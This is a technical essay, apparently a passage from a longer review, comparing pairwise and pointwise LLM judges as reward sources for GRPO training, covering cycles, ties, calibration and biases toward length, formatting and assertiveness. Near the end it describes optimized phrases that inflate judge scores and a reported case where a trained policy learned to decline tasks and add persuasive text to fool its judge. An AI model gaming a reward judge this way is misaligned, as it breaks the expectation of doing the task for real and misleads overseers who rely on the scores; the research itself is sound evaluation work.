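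Liu, Zhang and colleagues likewise treat cycles as random errors. They needn't be. *TAME* (2026) gives an example with three answers and three criteria:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First criterion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Second criterion | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Third criterion | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the answer that is better on more criteria wins, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. No verdict is mistaken, and repeating the comparisons would give the same cycle. A pairwise judge that works through a rubric and counts criteria could produce this cycle. All three answers have the same average, 0.6, so it makes sense to reward them equally.

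A third answer can also change a judge's verdict on the other two when the judge sees all three at once. Tripathi and colleagues had the Llama 3 judges rank A, B and C, then replaced C with D and checked whether the preference between A and B reversed. When the changed answer was listed last, the preference reversed in 10.5 percent of cases for the 8B model and 7.1 percent for the 70B model. When it was listed first, the rates were 17.0 and 13.5 percent. The experiment has no control in which the judge ranks the same three answers twice, so instability may account for some of the reversals. Still, the higher rates when the changed answer came first suggest that earlier answers affect how a listwise judge evaluates later ones.

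### What a cycle does to the reward

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. In a round robin, A, B and C each win two of their three comparisons and D wins none, so the advantages are 0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D. If C's win over A was a mistake, the policy loses the distinctions among the top three, but no worse answer gets a higher advantage than a better one. In a group of N answers, one wrong verdict changes an answer's win rate by only 1/(N − 1), so it has less effect in larger groups.

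Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. In an elimination bracket, whichever of A, B and C meets D in the first round wins, even though the judge's verdicts stay the same. If A meets D, for example, A advances, B beats C, and A beats B in the final. The policy then takes a large step toward an answer that won because of the draw.

Comparing everything with one fixed opponent has a similar weakness, because the ranking can depend on the opponent chosen. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a single baseline, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank throughout. A round robin matched human rankings slightly better than the benchmark's usual fixed baseline, with rank correlations of 0.964 and 0.950 respectively.

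Liu, Zhang and colleagues go further and delete the verdicts that cause cycles. They rank the answers in an order that fits most of the comparisons, discard any verdict that contradicts it, and reward each answer with its remaining wins minus losses. They trained Qwen3 policies of 14 and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the larger policy scored 0.9 points higher with the filtered rewards than with the best competing rewards, and the smaller policy 0.6 points higher, with margins of error around one point. The gains were clearer on the multi-turn MT-Bench, but on WritingBench the smaller policy did no better than with the best alternative.

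The filter can also introduce errors. In a bare cycle of three, each answer has one win and one loss, so the verdicts give no reason to put any of them first, and a round robin gives all three the same reward. The filter drops one verdict to put the answers in order, and the rewards become 1, 0 and −1, even if the answers are really equal, as in *TAME*'s example.

### Allowing ties

A tie option lets a judge avoid inventing differences between answers, but it makes judges less consistent by the usual measures. When Xu and colleagues let GPT-4-Turbo declare ties, the number of inconsistent sets of verdicts rose from 47 to 92 of 805. Most inconsistencies in *TrustJudge* also involved ties, partly because the standard procedure there recorded a tie whenever the verdicts from the two answer orders disagreed.

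Many of these cases are harmless. Suppose answers A, B and C deserve 8.6, 8.3 and 8.0, and the judge can't detect differences below 0.5. It will call A and B a tie, B and C a tie, and pick A over C. Both papers count that as an inconsistency, but any judge with this detection limit should give those verdicts. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rates are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which put the answers in the correct order.

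Wang, Song and colleagues reduced these inconsistencies by adding up the judge's probabilities over both answer orders before choosing a verdict, much as Wang, Zhang and Choi did. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of inconsistent sets of five fell from 15.2 to 4.4 percent, but accuracy rose only from 80.4 to 81.6 percent. The accuracy measure counts every tie as wrong, which favors any method that breaks ties.

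A tie option can also discard weak preferences that were correct more than half the time. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2 percent without a tie option and 73.2 percent with one. This loss is small enough that allowing ties seems worthwhile if the policy's answers are often equally good.

### Making scores and comparisons agree

Judges fail the fourth form of consistency most often. In *TrustJudge*, the winner of a comparison conflicted with the judge's own five-point scores for 23 percent of pairs with Llama-3.1-70B, 28 percent with GPT-4o and 37 percent with Llama-3.2-3B. Some of these conflicts come from rounding, because the count includes pairs with equal scores but a clear winner. Using a 100-point scale and averaging the scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, reduced the conflicts to 15, 23 and 29 percent. The remaining conflicts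 show that the two formats often measure somewhat different things.

Yang, Feng and colleagues tried to train a judge whose scores and comparisons agree. *FairJudge* starts from Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model that also reads images, and trains it in three stages. The model first learns to judge from written rubrics, then to prefer judgments that don't change with the order, length or formatting of the answers. The last stage uses GRPO, with rewards meant to align the model's comparisons with scores. On a benchmark of about 1,000 cases, the 8-billion-parameter version's scores and comparisons agreed 65.5 percent of the time, up from 60.6 percent before this training. DeepSeek-V3 reached only 52.9 percent despite having 671 billion parameters.

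That is a modest gain, and about a third of the cases still conflict. The benchmark also came from the same pipeline as the training data, which may inflate the result. On a separate test with human labels, agreement with people rose from 69.6 to 76.8 percent, so the training improved the judge. However, a version without the third stage already reached 74.5 percent. Yang and colleagues do not report that version's consistency, so it is unknown how much the third stage contributed to consistency.

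The reward in that stage also depends on more than self-agreement, because the judge receives it when its comparison matches reference scores from the data set rather than the judge's own scores. This is probably a strength, since a judge rewarded only for agreeing with itself could score and compare answers by length and still receive the full reward.

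## What it means for a score or a comparison to be calibrated

Calibration compares a judge's verdicts with something outside the judge, whereas the consistency checks compare them only with each other. People often cite calibration as a reason to prefer comparisons to scores. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) points out that comparing avoids the problem of raters inflating scores or changing their standards over time. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes tournament ratings as self-calibrating.

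"Calibrated" means different things for scores and comparisons. Scores are calibrated if the same number means the same quality for every prompt and at every stage of training. For example, a poem that gets an 8 in the first week should be as good as a research report that gets an 8 in the last. Comparisons are calibrated if the judge's confidence matches how often it is right. Among answers it gives a 70 percent chance of winning, 70 percent should be the better of their pair according to an outside standard, such as expert opinion.

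A judge can order every pair correctly and fail both tests. Suppose it compares two poems with each other and two reports with each other:

| Answer | Quality according to experts | Judge's score | Judge's confidence that it is the better of its pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 3 | 7 | 40% |
| Poem B | 5 | 8 | 60% |
| Report C | 6 | 7 | 40% |
| Report D | 9 | 8 | 60% |

Suppose a judge scores two poems, A and B, and two reports, C and D. It ranks B above A and D above C, as the experts do, but its scores are not calibrated, because a score of 7 corresponds to a quality of 3 for a poem and 6 for a report. As a result, it scores B above C although C is better. Its confidence in a comparison can also be miscalibrated. If it is always right when it compares two poems or two reports, its confidence in those comparisons should be 100 percent instead of the 60 percent it gives.

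A judge can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for training. This is true of a judge that gives every answer a 50 percent chance of being the better of its pair, since exactly half of all answers are.

Neither fault in the table would harm GRPO. Uniform underconfidence cancels out, just as inflated scores do. If every win counts as 0.6 and every loss as 0.4, a win rate of w becomes 0.4 + 0.2w, which gives the same advantages. Miscalibration does harm when it varies within a group. A judge that reports 90 percent confidence when the better answer is also the longer one, and 55 percent otherwise, distorts the gaps between the answers' rewards, and those gaps determine the advantages.

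### Strengths and their missing zero

The standard ways of turning choices into numbers are much older than language models. In "A law of comparative judgment" (1927), L. L. Thurstone modeled a choice between two items as a noisy reading of the difference between them. In the version that Shah and colleagues use, item i has a quality w_i, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the rater picks whichever item seems better:

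$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_i - w_j}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is the same formula that gave the accuracy of the hypothetical pairwise judge earlier, with σ in place of τ. The model that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 uses the logistic curve instead of the normal one, which makes it easier to fit. With strengths s_i and s_j,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

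Suppose a judge picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, odds of 7 to 3 correspond to a strength gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The gap between A and C is therefore about 1.69, and the model predicts that the judge picks A over C 84 percent of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 85 percent. If the judge actually picks A over C only 60 percent of the time, no single set of strengths describes its choices.

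Like the reward-model scores described earlier, these strengths are fixed only up to an added constant, so 1.69, 0.85 and 0 predict the same results as 101.69, 100.85 and 100. Three awful answers can therefore have the same strengths as three excellent ones. Comparisons aren't better calibrated in the sense that applies to scores, because they have no absolute level to calibrate.

Strengths for different prompts also don't share a scale. Shah and colleagues note that the model has a unique solution only if the comparisons link all the items, directly or through other items. GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so no comparison links a poem written for one prompt to a report written for another.

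The strengths also reflect the preferences of whoever made the choices. If a judge picks the longer answer 70 percent of the time, its choices may fit the model well, but the strengths will measure length. Someone has to label which answers are better to check whether a 70 percent preference is right 70 percent of the time.

How often a judge repeats its verdict depends on the sampling settings, which makes it a flawed substitute for confidence. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini repeated its usual verdict about ten percentage points more often with the temperature at zero than at the default. Unless its accuracy rose by the same amount, the repeat rate can't have been a calibrated measure of confidence at both settings.

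### When people compare better than they score

Comparing items could still produce more accurate judgments, regardless of its effect on the scale. Shah and colleagues tested this in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 workers either to enter a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into choices by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions, counting a tie as half an error.

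| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
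| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those tasks the "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other.

Comparing did better on all seven tasks. Differences between generous and strict workers can't explain this, because each converted choice came from two numbers that the same worker had entered. The scores and comparisons contained different kinds of random error, and people evidently don't compare two cities' distances by estimating each one and subtracting. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains why this difference in error matters. Because anyone can turn two scores into a choice, scores would have to hold at least as much information as comparisons if both contained the same kind of error.

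But the advantage varied widely, at 29 points for distances and only 2 for taglines, the task most like judging a piece of writing.

The time savings also need correcting, because workers who compared items gave fewer answers, each covering two items. Response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reuses data from the same research group, imply that each worker made five comparisons for the ten taglines and ten for the twenty search results. On these two subjective tasks, a single comparison therefore took longer than a single rating, at about 50 seconds versus 34 for taglines and 10.5 versus 9 for search results.

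A comparison also tells you less than a score, since it gives only a winner. Fewer errors per judgment might therefore not lead to better final estimates. Shah and colleagues worked out the smallest worst-case error that any estimation method can achieve with n judgments of d items, for large enough n. If each score has noise with standard deviation σ_c, the mean squared error per item is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

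For comparisons that follow Thurstone's model with noise σ_o, it lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right]$$

where B is the largest size that any item's quality can have. Both formats depend on n and d in the same way, so collecting more judgments doesn't change which one is better. The noise decides that. The factor κ is never above 1/4, and it falls toward zero as the possible gaps between items grow relative to the noise, because a contest that one item always wins reveals nothing about the size of the gap. The theory therefore favors comparing for items of similar quality, which is the usual situation within a GRPO group.

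The theorem is nearly useless as a practical threshold. With κ at its maximum of 1/4, the upper bound is 80dσ_o²/n, so comparisons are guaranteed to be more accurate only if scores are about nine times as noisy. Real data are more informative. Shah and colleagues took three tasks with known answers, drew five random workers from each format, estimated the qualities, and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons produced the better order on all three tasks. For distances, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation) was 0.547 from comparisons and 0.085 from scores, and the squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, the squared errors were almost equal, at 0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for scores.

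They advise collecting a few judgments in each format on items with known answers, measuring the noise, and then choosing a format. This procedure isn't specific to human judges, and it would take minutes with a language model judge.

### Judging academic papers

Huang and Zhou ran a large trial of this sort. GPT-4o-mini judged 232 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. It scored each paper from 1 to 10 and made 1,160 comparisons, so each paper took part in ten on average. The researchers converted the comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. An Elo rating is essentially a Bradley-Terry strength on a different scale, where a paper rated 147 points above another has a 70 percent chance of winning. The outside standard was the human reviewers' average score.

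The two formats ordered the papers about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.422 for scores and 0.410 for Elo. But the scores were inflated by an average of 2.1 points relative to the reviewers' scores, and 97 percent of them fell between 6 and 8. With a cutoff of 6 for acceptance, scoring rejected only 4.3 percent of the papers that reviewers had rated below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4 percent.

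Much of the large apparent advantage of comparisons in calibration comes from the rescaling. Elo ratings have no absolute level, so Huang and Zhou stretched them to fill the range from 1 to 10. The top paper gets a 10 and the bottom paper a 1, however good the batch is. If all 232 papers had been excellent, the same procedure would still have rejected some of them.

To remove this effect, Huang and Zhou gave each format its own cutoff, set to reject 59.5 percent of the 11,513 scored submissions, the share that reviewers had rated below 6. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for scores. Elo reached only 0.079, even though it used 12.5 judge calls per paper and scoring used three. This method requires the true share of weak papers, which a real conference could only estimate, but it shows convincingly that the scores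 held at least as much information about quality as Elo did and that the fixed cutoff was in the wrong place.

A test on the 232 papers that gave scoring and Elo ratings the same budget is even more relevant to choosing a reward. Averaging five scores per paper raised the scores' rank correlation from 0.396 to 0.482, compared with 0.410 for Elo.

These results come from one small model released in 2024. Two open-weight models performed worse overall, and no format was best with all three judges. Elo ratings also depend on the order of the comparisons, so fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all of them at once might do better. The results also depend on the standard used. On 126 papers with citation counts, Elo ratings correlated more strongly with citations than separate scores did (0.308 against 0.238), but scoring five papers together in one call reached 0.380, and the human reviewers' scores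 reached 0.568. The papers also covered different subjects, whereas GRPO compares answers to a single prompt. The results are good evidence that comparing does not necessarily fix calibration, but weaker evidence about which format better ranks the answers in a GRPO group.

Scores have a calibration problem because their level depends on the wording of the instructions. With a standard prompt in *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B identified 5.4 percent of the research proposals that experts considered unsound. With a more aggressive prompt, it identified 55.6 percent, but the share of sound proposals it recognized fell from 100 to 74.4 percent. Rewording a pointwise judge's instructions during training will therefore probably change what its scores mean.

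### When the judge can't tell which is better

Calibration problems are fixable if the judge can identify the better answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a task where that is doubtful, choosing between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each of the benchmark's 92 pairs had a clear winner in the view of one researcher, who scored the two proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence after discussing them with a colleague.

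The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's favorite 60 percent of the time. The others scored between 41 and 59 percent. The margins of error are about ten points either way, so none of those results is clearly different from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77 percent of the time.

They also had the models score one proposal at a time, to two decimal places, and checked which of each pair scored higher. Fable 5's accuracy was 58 percent this way and 60 percent when comparing. That difference is about two pairs out of 92, which is well within chance. Letting the model reason for longer helped far more, raising its accuracy from 48 to 60 percent when comparing and from 46 to 58 percent when scoring.

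Baig and colleagues estimated human performance from individual scores. For each pair of proposals, they drew one score per proposal, often from two different researchers, and checked which was higher. By this estimate, experts who score proposals separately beat the best model even when the model sees both proposals side by side.

Reinforcement learning may be an even harder setting. Fable 5 was right 69 percent of the time when the two proposals answered different prompts, but only 31 percent of the time when they answered the same prompt, as answers in a GRPO group always do. Baig and colleagues attribute this to models favoring the proposal that answers the prompt more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. Hiding the prompt raised Fable 5's accuracy on same-prompt pairs to 47 percent. The test included only 18 of these pairs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a judge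 that uses the wrong criterion will use it in both pairwise and pointwise formats.

Stable confidence did not guarantee accuracy. Swapping the order of the proposals changed Claude Opus 5's stated probabilities by only seven points on average, yet the model was right just 51 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues converted the probabilities into choices before scoring them, so the headline results don't show whether the models' confidence was calibrated. A calibrated judge that is right 60 percent of the time would report an average confidence of 60 percent in its choices.

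The benchmark has only 92 labels, and one researcher supplied 38 of them. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used few tokens and no web search.

Calibrating a judge on tasks like this is also difficult because researchers often disagree. Before any discussion or filtering, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53 percent of the time. If a share p of researchers prefers the first proposal, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 53 percent when p is about 62 percent. Even a judge that perfectly predicted how opinion was divided on every pair would match an individual researcher at most about 62 percent of the time. A well-calibrated judge would therefore rate most such pairs as close to a tie.

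## Irrelevant features that sway a judge

Averaging several verdicts reduces random error, but it can't correct a judge that consistently favors the wrong thing. Tripathi and colleagues call a feature a distractor if it has no bearing on the criterion the judge is supposed to apply. A confident tone is a distractor for a judge that should check only whether an answer follows formatting instructions, though it might matter if the criterion were persuasiveness.

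Suppose that one answer is better than another by d, that the worse answer has a distractor worth b to the judge, and that the judge estimates the gap between them with normally distributed noise τ. It picks the better answer with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d - b}{\tau}\right)$$

When two answers differ by 0.02 and the noise is 0.042, a judge without the bias picks the better one 68 percent of the time. If the distractor adds 0.03 to the worse answer's score, accuracy falls to 41 percent, which is below chance. Averaging four independent estimates halves the noise but lowers accuracy further, to 32 percent, because with less noise the bias determines the result more often.

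GRPO then trains the policy to produce the distractor. Suppose a judge scores eight equally good answers and gives the only assertive one a slightly higher reward than the other seven, which tie. The assertive answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, and the others get −0.38 each. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of the difference cancels out and even a slight preference for the tone has this effect. Once all eight answers are equally assertive, the tone no longer gives any of them an advantage, but nothing trains the policy to be less assertive. Length can keep giving an advantage for longer, because one of the eight answers is nearly always the longest.

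### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether the judging format changes how much distractors matter. They used four open-weight judges, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion, and had other models rewrite answers in one of three styles:

- **Assertiveness**, meaning confident and authoritative phrasing.
- **Prolixity**, meaning wordier and more complex language.
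- **Sycophancy**, meaning flattery and excessive agreement.

The rewriting instructions didn't allow changes to the facts, even to correct them. One answer to an arithmetic puzzle wrongly gave 15 as the number of people boarding a bus. The assertive version kept the 15 and called it "indisputable".

For comparisons, the researchers combined each judge's probabilities from both answer orders and allowed ties. For scores, they used a scale from 1 to 7 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities.

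The first dataset was MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, with answers from six older models. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the loser in one of the three styles, and asked the judge again. The table shows the percentage of preferences that flipped to the rewritten answer.

| Judge | Assertiveness, comparisons | Prolixity, comparisons | Sycophancy, comparisons | Average of all three, scores |
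|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.3 | 31.0 | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.5 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.0 | 35.5 | 37.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.5 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 8.9 |

Overall, about 35 percent of preferences flipped when judges compared responses and 9 percent when they scored them individually. The large judges were no more resistant than the small ones.

The second dataset had 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a program can check, such as using bullet points or including a keyword. The original and rewritten answers both followed all three instructions, so the correct verdict was a tie. Pointwise scores tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the judge, but pairwise comparisons produced a tie in only 2 to 7 percent.

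Such biases could also distort public rankings of models. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench more assertive, those models climbed sharply in a ranking based on Llama-3.3-70B's comparisons. A ranking based on the same judge's scores changed less.

### What a low flip rate can hide

A judge that gives every answer a 6 would get a perfect result on both of these tests, because it never changes its preference and always gives equally good answers the same score. The tests therefore partly reward insensitivity.

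Rounding alone can make an irrelevant feature affect pairwise judgments much more often than pointwise scores. Suppose an assertive tone adds 0.3 points to a judge's impression of an answer on a seven-point scale in both formats. If two answers are otherwise equally good, whole-number scores would favor the assertive one in only about 30 percent of cases and tie in the rest. A noiseless pairwise comparison with the same bias would pick the assertive answer every time.

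Rounding probably helps explain the ties, but it can't explain the flip rates on MT-Bench, because those scores were averages over probabilities. Tripathi and colleagues count a tie when two scores are identical. Averages over seven probabilities almost never are, so the tie rates presumably come from whole-number scores. Such ties can hide preferences, as Wang, Zhang and Choi found on RewardBench. A trainer who breaks ties by averaging over the judge's probabilities recovers these preferences, but also any slight bias toward an assertive tone, which GRPO can then turn into a full-sized advantage.

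The flip-rate experiment lacks a control with neutral rewriting. Averaged over the judges, the three styles flipped 35.5, 35.2 and 34.9 percent of comparisons, which are surprisingly similar rates for styles as different as flattery and academic prose. Some of the flips may therefore come from rewriting itself. The rewriter for MT-Bench was o3-mini, a much stronger writer than most of the models whose answers it edited, and better prose can be a real improvement on open-ended questions. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures how far a judge departs from its earlier preference, not whether it is accurate.

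For training, the useful measure is how much a distractor changes the verdict compared with a real difference in quality, because a coarse judge may respond weakly to both.

### Answers with a known winner

Tripathi and colleagues' test with worse answers comes closer to measuring this. For each formatting prompt, they created one answer that followed all three instructions and others that broke one, two or all three. They then made only the faulty answers assertive and had the two large judges compare or score the answers. Without the assertive tone, the judges could identify the better answer in both formats, especially when the other answer broke several instructions. With it, comparisons became much less accurate when the faulty answer broke one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scores barely changed. Insensitivity can't explain why scoring stayed accurate, since a judge that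 gave both answers the same score would not have identified the better one.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had already found the same pattern with other judges in *The Comparative Trap*. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, a benchmark in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. In one pair, the instruction is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the incorrect one lists applications from self-driving cars to fraud detection. They also tested 358 ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench. In both tests, they computed scores by averaging over the judge's probabilities. The table gives accuracy in percent.

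| Judge | Deceptive pairs, scores | Deceptive pairs, comparisons | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

All four judges were more accurate on the deceptive pairs when they scored each answer separately, and more accurate on the ordinary pairs when they compared the two answers directly. Seeing two answers together seems to make a judge respond more strongly to their visible differences, which helps when the more impressive answer is also the better one and hurts otherwise.

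At the start of training, a GRPO group probably resembles the ordinary pairs more than the deceptive ones. As the policy learns what the judge rewards, more of its answers will earn high rewards without being better, and the group will come to resemble the deceptive pairs. An early advantage for comparisons could therefore shrink or reverse during training, though neither experiment trained a policy.

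The disadvantage of comparisons on deceptive pairs falls from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may matter little for the strongest current judges. It matters more for small judges, which many training runs use. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that small judges did worse with comparisons on the hard chat questions in RewardBench, most of which come from the same deceptive collection. When their three small judges scored answers separately, averaging over the probabilities of the possible scores, they were right 49 to 59 percent of the time, depending on the judge and on whether it reasoned first. When they scored the two answers side by side, their accuracy was 39 to 45 percent, below chance. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, from 80 percent with separate scoring to 71 percent with side-by-side scoring, but it was 79 percent when the model simply chose a winner.

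Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 mistaken comparisons and found that 64 accurately described what was wrong with the worse answer, even though the judge had chosen it. They therefore had the judge analyze each answer in a separate call before comparing the two. Accuracy on the deceptive pairs rose from 36 to 54 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 68 to 78 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but hardly changed for GPT-4o. Requesting both analyses in the same call as the comparison raised accuracy by at most two percentage points for these three judges, so most of the benefit came from analyzing the answers separately. Separate analyses would add only modest computation in GRPO, because each answer's analysis can be reused in all of its comparisons.

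Both experiments mostly test whether an answer follows instructions, which favors scoring because a judge can check this without seeing another answer. The quality of an essay often can't be checked this way, so a second answer might help the judge more than it distracts it.

### Length, formatting and language

Newer judges are still swayed by appearance, at least in comparisons. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarized 200 Guardian science articles, and four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compared the summaries. The longer summary won 74 percent of the time, though the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Longer summaries may have been better, since they can hold more information. The researchers then had the models revise each summary until a word counter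 found it close to a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary still won 57 percent of the time, even though the average difference was about one word.

When the summaries were equal in length, their position in the prompt swayed the judges. Swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict for 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout. The judges mostly favored the summary next to the article, whether it came first or second. Allowing a verdict of "equal" and having the judge reflect on each criterion separately reduced disagreements between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent. Zarei and colleagues had no human labels, so they can't say whether the remaining verdicts were more accurate.

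Controlling the length of the answers is probably more reliable than telling the judge to ignore it. In their formatting test, Tripathi and colleagues told the judges to ignore length, and the judges still favored wordier answers.

Formatting can have an even larger effect. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges preferred the markdown-formatted version of an answer, with features such as headings and bullet points, in 73 to 97 percent of pairs. Human annotators preferred it in 57 percent, so readability explains only a small part of the judges' preference. Having judges reason before the verdict reduced the bias, but most of it remained.

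*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found a length bias of at most 0.010 in comparisons, about a tenth of the effects in studies from 2023. This does not necessarily contradict the result for summaries, because the two studies measured the bias differently, and answers on MT-Bench often differ clearly in quality, which makes length less likely to decide the verdict. Samples from a single policy are more like the closely matched summaries.

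An answer's language affects both pairwise and pointwise judges. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges, including GPT-5.1, choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that pointwise judges give lower scores to answers in less widely used languages.

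Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested only pointwise scoring, with ten recent judges including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The judges rated single sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and their average ratings were usually close to people's. But they rated toxicity 0.31 points too high when they used a scale from −3 to 3. That error would be largely harmless in GRPO if it raised all the scores in a group equally. A bias toward markdown would do more harm because answers in a group differ in how much markdown they use.

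None of these newer studies tests the same judges on the same distractors in both formats, so the direct evidence that pairwise comparison amplifies such biases still comes from models released in 2024 or earlier.

### Text written to fool the judge

Deliberately misleading text can inflate scores more easily than it can sway comparisons. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched automatically for short phrases that would improve a judge's assessment of any text they were added to. With Flan-T5, a 3-billion-parameter model, as the judge, a four-word phrase raised average scores from 2.9–3.9 to 4.3–4.7 out of 5. Similar phrases optimized against comparisons raised an answer's average chance of winning from 50 percent to only 51–57 percent.

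Flan-T5 was often a poorer judge when scoring than when comparing, which might have made its scores easier to manipulate. But the difference in robustness was also large for dialogue continuity, where the two formats agreed with people about equally well. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase can present a scoring judge with unfamiliar input that it scores highly for no good reason, whereas in a comparison the phrase has to make the judge prefer the text containing it to the other text. The phrases for scoring also worked on some larger judges, with mixed success, but the researchers did not test the phrases for comparisons on larger judges.

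These results don't conflict with Tripathi and colleagues'. A judge may overvalue an assertive tone, which is an ordinary feature of writing, and a second answer without it makes the tone stand out more. An optimized phrase is abnormal text that disrupts the judgment itself, and a normal answer alongside it gives the judge a point of comparison. A policy can produce an assertive tone from the first step of training, so that weakness probably matters earlier. Producing abnormal text takes more exploration, but training searches for whatever the judge rewards, so a long run may still find it.

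*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* followed that search for up to 1,200 steps. Its main experiments used pointwise judges that scored answers from 0 to 9, and the reward was the average score weighted by the judge's probabilities. The judges were Qwen3 models trained to imitate the verdicts of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also evaluated the finished policies. The policies had 4 to 8 billion parameters.

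With judges that scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned close to the maximum reward while gpt-oss-120b rated their answers lower and lower. Larger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it, and neither a penalty for moving away from the original model nor rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b solved the problem. Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving in gpt-oss-120b's ratings. The judges' accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict this difference, since the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (agreement coefficients of 87.8 and 85.9 out of 100).

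The improvement came largely from deception. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the smaller reasoning judge. The policy consistently declined the task and added text meant to persuade the judge that declining was correct. Gpt-oss-120b accepted these answers even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the tactic.

The same policy had learned its strategy from a pointwise judge, but the strategy also worked on a different, pairwise one. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy scored 89.6 percent.

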